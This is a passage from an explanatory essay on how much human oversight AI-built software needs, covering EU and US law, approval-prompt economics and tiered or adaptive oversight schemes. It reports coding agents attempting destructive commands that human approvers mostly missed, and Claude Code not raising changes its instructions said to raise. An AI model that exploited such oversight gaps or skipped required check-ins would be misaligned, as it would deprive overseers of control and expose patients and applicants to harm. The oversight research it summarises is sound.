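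Lewis Silkin expects organisations to document their training and awareness programmes without certifying each person's competence. An hour on how to test an app with two made-up patients would probably be useful training for the clinic manager. But a general slideshow about AI might satisfy the law just as well, so Article 4 gives patients little protection. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the owner of the expense tracker doesn't have even this duty.

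### When the rules start

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as the ranking tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators' two main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated.

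Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards. It also explains that a high-risk system in service before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exception applies to each type and model of system. An employer that builds its own ranking tool and starts using it in 2026 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years, while a competitor that builds a different one in 2028 could not. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

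Software built with an agent may not keep the exception for long. A personnel officer can add a new scoring method in an afternoon and may not realise that this could count as a significant change.

### Data protection law already applies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It applies whether a person or an AI wrote the software. The clinic is the "controller" because it decides why and how its site handles patients' data. A patient's reason for visiting is health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. The clinic must design the site with data protection in mind, secure the data in proportion to the risk, and regularly test whether its security works. It also needs a contract with any platform that stores the data for it.

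If the booking page exposes patients' details, the clinic must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. It must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. Patients can claim compensation, including for distress, and the authority can impose a fine.

In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to show that its measures were appropriate. The clinic would therefore need evidence, such as a test record showing that one made-up patient couldn't open another's booking, or an outside programmer's notes on the access rules. The GDPR doesn't specifically require code review, but a clinic that had neither tested the access rules nor had them reviewed would have little evidence that its measures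 were appropriate.

Data protection law may also apply to the ranking tool before the AI Act does. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. In another judgment that month, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a ranking that the personnel officer nearly always follows might count as an automated decision, even though the officer officially makes the choice.

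### The Cyber Resilience Act and the website gap

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It covers AI-built software only if it reaches users in a form they run themselves, such as a phone app or a desktop program, so it mostly leaves out websites. The Commission's guidance of July 2026, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, excludes software that users only access remotely, and treats websites as covered only when they support a covered product.

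Suppose the clinic also releases a phone app for bookings. Because patients install the app, it can be a covered product, and the booking system behind it counts as part of that product if the app can't work without it. The law could therefore cover the same leaky code when patients use the app but not when they use a browser, even though an attacker could exploit it either way.

A free app can still fall under the law. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, a free app is commercial if its maker earns money from other services through it, or requires personal data for more than security or compatibility. A booking app that collects names and reasons for visits probably meets that test. Small companies are not exempt.

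The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A non-programmer who sells an app is therefore its manufacturer, even if an agent wrote all of the code. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first notice within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72, and a final report later. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. Someone who can't read code may need help working out what the report should contain.

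The other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the product's security risks, keep technical documentation, test regularly, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Someone who builds an app in a weekend and sells it could have to provide security updates for years. Manufacturers will also have to exercise due diligence over the app's components, which would include packages that an agent chose and installed without asking.

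Later changes can create new duties. According to Lewis Silkin, a security fix that adds no new risk doesn't legally make an app a new product, but a feature that opens a new route for attackers might. If someone else makes a substantial modification, that person becomes the manufacturer, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, the new manufacturer is responsible only for the modified parts.

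Free open-source software is mostly exempt when nobody makes money from it. When the law does apply to an open-source project, it holds the people who control releases responsible, not everyone who contributes code.

### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet.

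A non-programmer who publishes an app commercially counts as its manufacturer here too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product or has one developed and markets it under their own name. Being unable to read the code is no defence. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, judged by the best knowledge available anywhere rather than what the builder knew.

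| What the builder does | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an expense tracker on a home laptop | Not covered | Not covered |
| Publishes free open-source code with no commercial purpose | Generally not covered | Not covered |
| Sells an app that customers install | Covered | Covered |
| Sells access to a service in the browser | Generally not covered | Covered |
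| Runs a clinic's free booking site | Generally not covered | Probably covered, but only for some kinds of harm |

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If a non-programmer sells a photo organiser that deletes a customer's family pictures, the customer may have a claim. The directive doesn't cover privacy breaches or discrimination by themselves, so a patient whose booking details leak would usually have to rely on the GDPR, and a rejected applicant on equality law.

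The toolmaker's liability is less clear. If an app sends each request to an AI model, the model could be a component of the product, and its developer could be liable for a defect in it. If a model only wrote the code and doesn't help run the app, it looks more like a factory tool than a component. A platform that supplies the login system or the database is easier to treat as a component maker, because its software runs whenever somebody uses the app.

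Builders without records are also at a disadvantage in court. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove, but only if the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

The law is a directive, so each of the 27 EU member states had to pass its own legislation by 9 December 2026. In a country that has not done so, injured people may have to rely on older national rules, under which software is less certain to count as a product. Countries can also vary some details, including the defence for undiscoverable defects, so a builder who sells across the EU needs to check the law in each country. Claims based on carelessness still depend on national law too, because the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

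### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14. Since 2023, AI companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, mostly about testing and securing their own models. Those commitments don't require a clinic to check what an agent has built for it.

Older federal laws do apply. An American clinic that bills insurers electronically generally has to follow the health privacy law HIPAA, so it must assess the risks to patients' electronic data and have a suitable contract with any platform that stores the data. All 50 states also require organisations to notify people of certain data breaches. As in Europe, these duties depend on the data, not on how the software was written.

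Several states and cities have rules on AI in hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment in ways that result in discrimination, and has required them to tell people about its use. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools, but only those that substantially assist or replace human discretion. A New York employer can therefore argue that the audit rule doesn't apply because its recruiters use a ranking as one factor among many. The European Commission rejects a similar argument in its examples.

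Most other AI-built software falls mainly under contract and negligence law. AI companies and app platforms commonly disclaim responsibility for what their tools produce and limit what a customer can recover from them. A clinic that accepts such terms may have to bear most of a loss itself. The terms don't bind patients who never agreed to them, so a patient can still sue the clinic for negligence.

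A negligence claim depends on whether the clinic took reasonable care. Some American courts use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if:

```
cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss
```

Suppose the test with two made-up patients costs $10 of the manager's time, and skipping it creates a 2% chance of a leak that does $50,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the test looks careless. A full code review for $5,000 would cost more than the expected loss, so the formula wouldn't require it, though it might require a short review of the access rules. These numbers are invented, and courts seldom have good ones, but the formula shows why a cheap, well-known check can become a legal expectation without any statute. Patients may still lose their case if they can't show that the leak caused them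 concrete harm.

Third parties can sometimes bring claims against toolmakers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the maker of a screening tool, on the theory that the maker acted as an agent of the employers that used it. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Both were early rulings that let the cases continue without deciding who was liable.

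Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote. The award was only a few hundred dollars and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but the clinic would be unlikely to do better by blaming its coding agent.

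### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee "effectively". An employer could try to show this by documenting that it trained the personnel officer, gave them authority to override the ranking, and installed a stop button, or by measuring whether the officer notices bad rankings. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this as a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take more resources and depend heavily on context.

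In Anthropic's trial, a checklist would have recorded that a person had to approve each action and could refuse, but only the planted commands showed how rarely the testers refused.

Automation bias is especially hard to regulate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 only requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. A personnel officer can know about it and still follow the ranking when tired or rushed. The bias also depends on workload and time pressure, which the employer controls, and they argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal with this adequately. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring support for the overseer, but it doesn't define how much is enough.

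A regulator would struggle to prove the bias in any single case. An officer who agrees with the tool about an applicant may have relied on it blindly, or may have read the application and reached the same view. The pattern becomes visible only over many decisions, mainly those where somebody knows the tool was wrong.

The employer can create such cases by planting misranked applications, but a small test proves less than it seems to. If the officer catches all ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%:

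```
0.74^10 ≈ 0.05
```

An officer who catches only 74% of bad rankings would have about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten. Catching 30 out of 30 would raise the lower limit from 74% to about 90%. The employer should also count how often the officer changes a correct ranking, because someone who distrusted every ranking would catch all the planted bad ones. The officer shouldn't know when a test is under way, because the result would then show only how they work when they expect one.

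The law doesn't specify what score would be good enough. There is also no harmonised European standard on human oversight yet. An employer who followed one would be presumed to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that such standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least let the requirement change with the evidence. Langer and colleagues also raise the problem of when to repeat a test. A result for one version of the ranking tool may not hold after the officer has an agent rewrite the scoring, or after the AI model behind the tool changes.

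Employers also have an incentive not to test their oversight. An employer that tests its officer and finds that they catch two bad rankings out of ten has written evidence that its oversight doesn't work. Keeping only training certificates avoids creating that evidence. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for test results whenever a system affects people's jobs or rights, and by treating a poor result that led to repairs more leniently than no result.

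## How much oversight does each level of risk need?

Under the EU AI Act, whether software needs human oversight depends on what people use it for. The requirement will probably apply to the ranking tool, but employers have to decide for themselves how much oversight the booking site and most other AI-built software need. The same level of oversight doesn't work for all of it. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), applying one standard to very different agents creates "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". If a clinic sent every small tool to a programmer for review, it would soon run out of money for programmers, but without any review it would publish its booking site with code that no programmer had read.

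### Six factors

Severity is how much harm a failure would do. Anthropic graded harm in its customers' sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale mixes severity with reversibility. Judging the two separately is more useful, because a backup can reverse a deletion but nothing can reverse a leak.

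Whether an action can be undone depends on where it happens as well as what it is. Deleting a file does little harm if the project's history keeps a copy. Restoring a system doesn't undo every effect, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts the remaining effects separately. Restoring the clinic's database, for example, doesn't help a patient who has already made a wasted trip. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it got wrong, but it can't take back an email to somebody outside the company.

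The amount of oversight needed depends partly on how many people are exposed to the risk and whether they chose it. It also depends on how sensitive the data is, especially if the agent's memory keeps data between sessions.

An agent's reach is what it can read, change and contact. An agent that can only read a database can't damage it, though it might still leak the contents. An agent that controls a whole computer can do nearly anything its user can.

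The last factor is the builder's ability to judge the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed defects that gave no outward sign. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the defect. For the booking site, the agent's own tests are a generic check, while the manager's test with two made-up patients checks directly for the leak.

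It is safer to let the worst factor set the minimum level of oversight than to combine the factors into one score. An average could rate the booking site as medium risk because the agent's narrow reach offset the health data. Once the minimum is set, the builder can look for factors to improve. Severity and sensitivity mostly depend on the software's purpose, but the builder can usually limit reach in the settings and can improve reversibility in an afternoon by making and testing a backup.

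### When is a check worth its cost?

A simple model helps to compare checks. A check is worth making when:

```
p × L × d > c
```

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is the share of harmful actions that only this check would stop, and c is the cost of the check. Learned Hand's formula for negligence makes nearly the same comparison, but without d, because it assumes that the precaution works.

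Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and would cost $50,000, and a person takes 20 seconds to answer a prompt. At $60 an hour, those 20 seconds cost $0.33. All of these numbers are assumptions. The values of d come from Anthropic's trial, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a person's approval is the only check, each prompt is worth:

```
0.0001 × $50,000 × 0.136 = $0.68
```

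That is about twice what it costs. If an automated reviewer has already checked the action, the person adds much less. The reviewer allowed 116 of the trial's 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. The person's added detection, d, is 6 ÷ 1,053, or 0.0057, which makes the prompt worth about $0.03. The prompt then pays for itself only if the loss is more than about $585,000.

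| Who checks | Added detection | Value of a prompt if L is $50,000 | Loss above which a $0.33 prompt pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, average in the trial | 13.6% | $0.68 | $24,500 |
| Person alone, early in a session | about 17% | $0.85 | $19,600 |
| Person alone, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $0.25 | $66,700 |
| Person after an automated reviewer | 0.57% | $0.03 | $585,000 |

The last row is based on six commands, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. That would put the threshold between about $290,000 and $1.2 million. The threshold also depends on p. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the threshold for adding an extra human check would be $58,500.

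More attentive review would help, but asking the engineer less often would help far more. If a careful engineer caught half of what the automated reviewer misses, d would rise to about 0.055, nearly ten times the rate in the trial. Careful reading takes longer, though, and at two minutes a prompt each check would cost $2, which is worth spending only if a harmful action would cost more than about $360,000. If the engineer instead saw only a short list of risky actions, of which one in 100 was harmful, and caught half of the harmful ones, each $2 check would be worth $250.

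Each prompt takes up a reviewer's attention as well as their time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Sending every action to this simulated reviewer let more danger through than sending only some, because routine requests used up the attention that a dangerous one needed. This result follows from the assumption that people tire, so it doesn't show what share of actions is best to send to real reviewers.

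*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a related model for choosing what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. In the model, harm per action grows as more actions go unreviewed, because one mistake leads to another. If the expected harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. The share falls to 8% when the expected harm is four-fifths of the review cost, and once the harm exceeds the cost, a person should review everything. With the numbers used here, the expected harm is $5 an action (0.0001 × $50,000) and a review costs $0.33, so a person would review every action. That result depends on the assumption that a reviewed action is safe, which matters more than anything else in the calculation when reviewers miss six dangerous actions out of seven. Mistakes can still lead to further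 mistakes, which is a reason to favour checking an agent's plan over checking its later commands.

Review can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for deciding when a person should check data that software has read from a document. Review pays only if:

```
q < 1 − r − c/L
```

In this rule, q is the chance that the item is already correct and r is the chance that it is wrong after review. If there are as many errors after review as before, review isn't justified, however large the loss. This would be the case if a personnel officer corrected five unfair rankings but made five fair ones unfair.

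### Where a person's time goes further

Checks vary as much in the work they take as in their benefit. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, argues that an AI tool is worth using even with full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The clinic manager can try the booking site as a second patient in ten minutes. The personnel officer can only tell whether an applicant deserves 200th place by reading the application, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

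The same formula works for a finished program. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps in the audit of 200 published apps. Assume there is a 5% chance that somebody exploits such a flaw within a year, and that a programmer who spends two hours on the access rules, for $200, finds half of these flaws. The review pays if a leak would cost more than:

```
$200 ÷ (0.64 × 0.05 × 0.5) = $12,500
```

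If the manager's own ten-minute test costs $10 and also finds half of the flaws, it is worth doing when the possible loss is more than $625. The 5% and the detection rates are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for approving individual commands to look like a better use of the clinic's money, because harmful commands are rare, a flaw in a published app is likely, and the programmer has to check the app only once.

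Reducing L is often cheaper than raising d. After reading Anthropic's results, Willison wanted to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If the agent works on a copy of the database filled with made-up patients, a deletion might cost $50 of somebody's time instead of $50,000. At that loss, prompting a human is worth less than a tenth of a cent even without an automated reviewer, so the clinic can stop using the prompts.

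### What the formula leaves out

The formula suits losses that are small, frequent and borne by the person who decided not to check. If a developer loses an hour's work twice a month, the average describes the harm quite well.

Expected loss is a poor measure of irreversible harm. Money can't restore a patient's privacy after an employer learns about a psychiatric appointment, so any figure for L, the size of the loss, is partly a moral choice. Expected loss is also an average, which can hide the risk of ruin. A company with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all its records has an expected loss it could easily afford, but it couldn't keep operating if the loss happened.

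The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. When the clinic skips a check, it saves the cost, but its patients are harmed if the check was needed. The clinic should count their losses in L as if they were its own, but it has a reason to guess low and makes the estimate without the patients' input.

Failures can also happen together. A second reviewer adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first. An agent that misunderstands its task may attempt several harmful actions within an hour, so a rate of one in 10,000 can mean none for a year and then several in one afternoon. And when a platform's standard template contains a flaw, every clinic that uses the template has that flaw at the same time.

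Finally, the formula counts only the faults a person catches. It leaves out the benefit of having somebody who made the decision, can explain it to a patient and can change it. That benefit remains even when the person finds no faults, provided they had enough knowledge and authority to make a real decision.

### Fixed stops at the top

These omissions matter most when harm is severe and permanent and falls on outsiders. In those cases, organisations should use fixed stops, where the agent can't continue until a competent person decides whether it should, however good its record and however low the estimate of p. Estimates of p are also least reliable for rare disasters, because hardly any have happened.

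Zhou and colleagues' model of when to check counts only time, and they suggest that later work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. IMDA recommends human approval before an agent permanently deletes data, makes a payment or sends a message, and before final decisions in fields such as healthcare. It also recommends blocking an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached. Checking the output afterwards can't replace approval beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such checks don't reliably catch agents' errors, and that testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance.

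The evidence on approvals suggests that when a mandatory stop is one more prompt among hundreds, people approve almost anything and the stop adds no safety. A stop therefore has to be rare, plainly worded and sent to someone who has time to look. IMDA suggests asking for a written reason before the person approves or rejects a high-risk action, which makes it harder to click without thinking.

A stricter control is to bar the agent from some tasks entirely, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, lets an agent handle the company's own IT requests but blocks it from production deployments and changes to security or permissions, which people do themselves. These tasks make up about 10% of requests, so Dayos gives up little automation by reserving them for people.

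### The three programs

The six factors give quite different results for the expense tracker, the ranking tool and the booking site.

| Factor | Expense tracker | Ranking tool | Booking site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Wrong totals; lost files if the agent errs while building | People unfairly lose a chance at a job | Strangers learn why patients see a doctor |
| Reversibility | Good, if the laptop has a backup | Poor once rejections have gone out | Good for lost bookings with a tested backup; none for a leak |
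| People exposed | The owner, who chose the risk | Several hundred applicants who never see the tool | Every patient who books |
| Data | Household spending | Work histories, sometimes with health or family details | Health data |
| Agent's reach | Everything on the laptop, unless a sandbox limits it | Application files and an outside AI model | Made-up bookings before publication; possibly live data afterwards |
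| Builder's ability | Can add up a month's receipts | Can judge one application, but not easily the fairness of the whole order | Can test as a patient, but cannot read the access rules |

The next table gives a reasonable amount of oversight for each level of risk. It is a judgement based on the evidence about approvals, automated reviewers and published apps, and nobody has tested these exact combinations.

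| | Expense tracker | Ranking tool | Booking site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's permissions | Works freely inside one folder; cannot open other files or connect to a bank | Builds with made-up applications; cannot send rejections or alter the originals | Builds with made-up patients; cannot publish, delete live data or change live access rules |
| Automatic checks | Automated reviewer for anything outside the folder; regular backups | The same, plus paired applications that differ only in a name or a career break, and an alert if rankings shift | The same as the tracker, plus a test after each change that a second patient is refused, and a scan before publication |
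| Human decisions | Whether the totals look right | Whether to rank people at all, which criteria count, and every rejection | Who may see what, when to publish, and every later change to access |
| Reviewer's competence | The owner is enough | A recruiter who knows the job and has time to read, and somebody able to test for bias | The manager for the purpose and hands-on tests; a programmer for the access rules |
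| Records | The project's history | Criteria, scores, changed rankings and results of planted errors | What the manager and programmer tested, what they did not, and who accepted the gap |

The expense tracker needs the least oversight, and most of it protects the laptop while the agent is working. Once the sandbox and backup are in place, the owner can ignore the code. If the tracker gets March's expenses wrong, the owner finds out and is the only one affected.

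For the booking site, the agent might stop for the manager's decision once before the site opens and perhaps once a month after that. Each decision would be about something the manager can understand, such as whether receptionists may now see the reason for a visit. The agent can write and test without interruption between those stops. It has more freedom than it would under a setting that asks about every command, and patients are better protected because someone who understands the access rules has read them.

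The ranking tool is the hardest case. According to IMDA, the recruitment software company X0PA keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to recognise common failures, such as misreading an unusual career. That is better than checking only at the end. But if there are 400 applications and the officer reads only the top 20, the tool has in effect rejected the other 380. Reading all 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. An employer that can't spare the time should give the tool a smaller task, such as sorting applications by the type of job sought, instead of relying on a checkpoint that covers one applicant in 20.

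### Fixed tiers

Most organisations that grade oversight use a few fixed tiers. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. Considering whether review is realistic is a good idea that many schemes leave out. Dayos's account shows that tiers are workable, but it gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it whether they are safe.

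Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three tiers for AI-written code in banks and other regulated companies. If the code affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, such as approving loans, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything and approves the release afterwards. If it affects customers in other ways, a person approves only the release. Internal tools go out automatically, with monitoring. Kang estimates that this would keep about 91% of the speed of ungoverned agents:

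```
70% × 0.98 + 20% × 0.85 + 10% × 0.55 ≈ 0.91
```

The first number in each pair is the assumed share of work in a tier, and the second is the assumed speed there. The sum shows why tiers are attractive, since even a severe slowdown reduces overall speed only slightly if it affects a tenth of the work. The reduction would be much larger at a company whose work is mostly loan approvals.

With fixed tiers, staff know in advance what they need approval for, and neither an impatient user nor a persuasive agent can argue a task into a lower tier. But flawed rules can put risky tasks in the wrong tier. Kang scores reversibility and data sensitivity, but the published procedure considers them only for code that indirectly affects customers. An internal script that permanently deletes staff records could therefore end up in the automatic tier. The ranking tool could too, if nobody had put recruitment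 on the list of regulated functions.

A more serious objection is that tiers miss a harmless app that becomes risky as it grows. Suppose the owner of the expense tracker shares it with a partner, adds a login so both can use it on their phones, and later lets 30 friends join. One of them asks for a link to their bank. Each change takes an evening and seems minor. The tracker now holds the financial records of 32 people behind an access rule that nobody has checked, and it is still in the lowest tier because no one had a reason to reclassify it.

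### Schemes that adjust

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that regulators and organisations should keep measuring systems instead of classifying them once. They propose measuring three dimensions: how much authority the AI has over decisions, how independently it works, and how responsibility is shared among the people involved. A system that crosses a threshold on any of these needs a different kind of oversight. For example, when people can no longer verify every output, they should audit samples instead.

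Engin and Hand suggest tracking how often people override a system, to detect when it is taking over their decisions. No risk tier can catch that change. Suppose the personnel officer moves 30 in every 100 applicants up or down the tool's ranking during the first month, but only two in every 100 a year later. The code is the same and the officer still officially decides, but the tool may have taken over the decision. The ranking may also have improved, so the employer would have to insert some bad rankings and see whether the officer corrects them.

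Engin and Hand admit that nobody has validated measures for their three dimensions, and that rules that change too often leave people unsure which ones apply to them. They recommend a hybrid in which fixed categories, such as those in the EU AI Act, set the minimum requirements, and oversight is adjusted within each category based on measurement.

Feng and colleagues propose a less flexible approach, autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. In one suggested method, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no human help, then gets a little more help in each round until it succeeds often enough. The amount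 of help it needs indicates its level of autonomy.

A certificate would help the clinic choose a tool, because the manager can't assess an agent's behaviour without help. But that test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks, not how much harm it does when it fails. A certificate also wouldn't show whether the person using the agent can supervise it. An agent certified to ask before risky steps could be quite safe with an engineer and much less safe with someone who approves every request.

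### Hedwig and the problem of careless users

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from each developer when to ask. It keeps two kinds of rules. The program around the AI model enforces hard constraints, such as a ban on changing the production settings, regardless of the model's output. Softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, goes into the model's instructions when relevant.

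A separate statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it affects, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later, and those below 0.20 made Hedwig stop and ask. Each developer decision adjusts the model's weights. Developers can see the thresholds and withdraw trust from one part of a project without resetting the rest.

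Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. An AI judge decided that four of the 11 changes needed the cautious developer's approval.

| | Check-ins with the cautious developer | Needed check-ins caught | Check-ins with the permissive developer (none needed) |
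|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

Claude Code did not raise two changes that its instructions had explicitly told it to raise, which is one more reason to enforce important limits outside the model. The test provides little evidence about whether Hedwig's learning works, because it was a single run with invented developers and left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The learned weights also look odd. By the paper's explanation of the signs, the cautious developer's history made risky types of change count slightly more in favour of automatic approval than before, and the permissive developer's history did the opposite.

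The main objection to a system like this is that it may learn from a user's careless approvals. Hedwig infers that a developer prefers fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of its requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests, so most of them would probably meet that threshold. A developer who clicks "yes" without reading can have much the same approval rate as one who reads carefully and agrees. Hedwig takes some account of how carefully a developer reviews changes, and it still checks in about security-sensitive files, but it doesn't yet consider whether a change can be reversed.

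Fixed schemes can make the same mistake. One of Kang's conditions for moving work to a lower tier is that reviewers reject less than 5% of it. IMDA treats a low rejection rate as a possible sign that people are approving without thinking, and suggests also looking at how quickly they respond. A 3% rejection rate could therefore lead one company to give an agent more freedom and another to investigate.

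Approvals alone shouldn't justify loosening oversight. Planted errors, tests the agent couldn't edit, and incident records provide better evidence. An adaptive system can safely tighten its own checks, since a wrong guess adds only a few extra questions. Loosening them should require a decision by someone other than the person being asked to approve, and no amount of good history should remove a fixed stop. Within those limits, learning is useful. If a developer has sensibly approved the same kind of change to the same test files 50 times, asking again mostly uses up their attention.

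### When to classify software again

Neither kind of scheme works unless something prompts people to look again. Kang moves work to a higher tier immediately after an incident, an anomaly, a change in regulation, a wider scope or a new link to a regulated function. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a new tool or a new environment invalidates an agent's certificate, although renewal could be quick if the change is minor. For AI-built software in general, these events should trigger a new classification:

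- **New people:** the software goes from one user to several, from staff to the public, or to a group such as children.
- **New data:** it starts to hold health, financial or identity records, or real data replaces made-up data.
- **New powers:** the software or its agent can now write where it could only read, or can send messages, spend money or publish.
- **New weight:** people begin to follow a suggestion that they used to question.
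- **New hands:** the owner leaves, or the person who could read the code does.
- **New model or agent:** an update changes how the tool behaves, so old test results may no longer apply.
- **A near miss:** something almost went wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

Moving software down a level needs more evidence than moving it up. Kang requires at least 20 clean releases in a row, no anomalies and the approval of compliance staff. Twenty is a modest number. If one release in seven caused a problem, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 20 clean ones:

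```
(6/7)^20 ≈ 0.05
```

That may be good enough for an internal tool whose failures anyone can undo. For the booking site, even 300 clean releases would rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and "clean" would mean only that nobody had reported a leak.

Non-programmers can't be expected to watch for these triggers, but the platform can detect several of them automatically, such as when an app gets its first outside user, is connected to a bank, or starts collecting dates of birth. It could then pause publication and ask the app's owner who should be able to see the new information. The owner can answer without reading code, and the agent can turn the answer into an access rule and a test.
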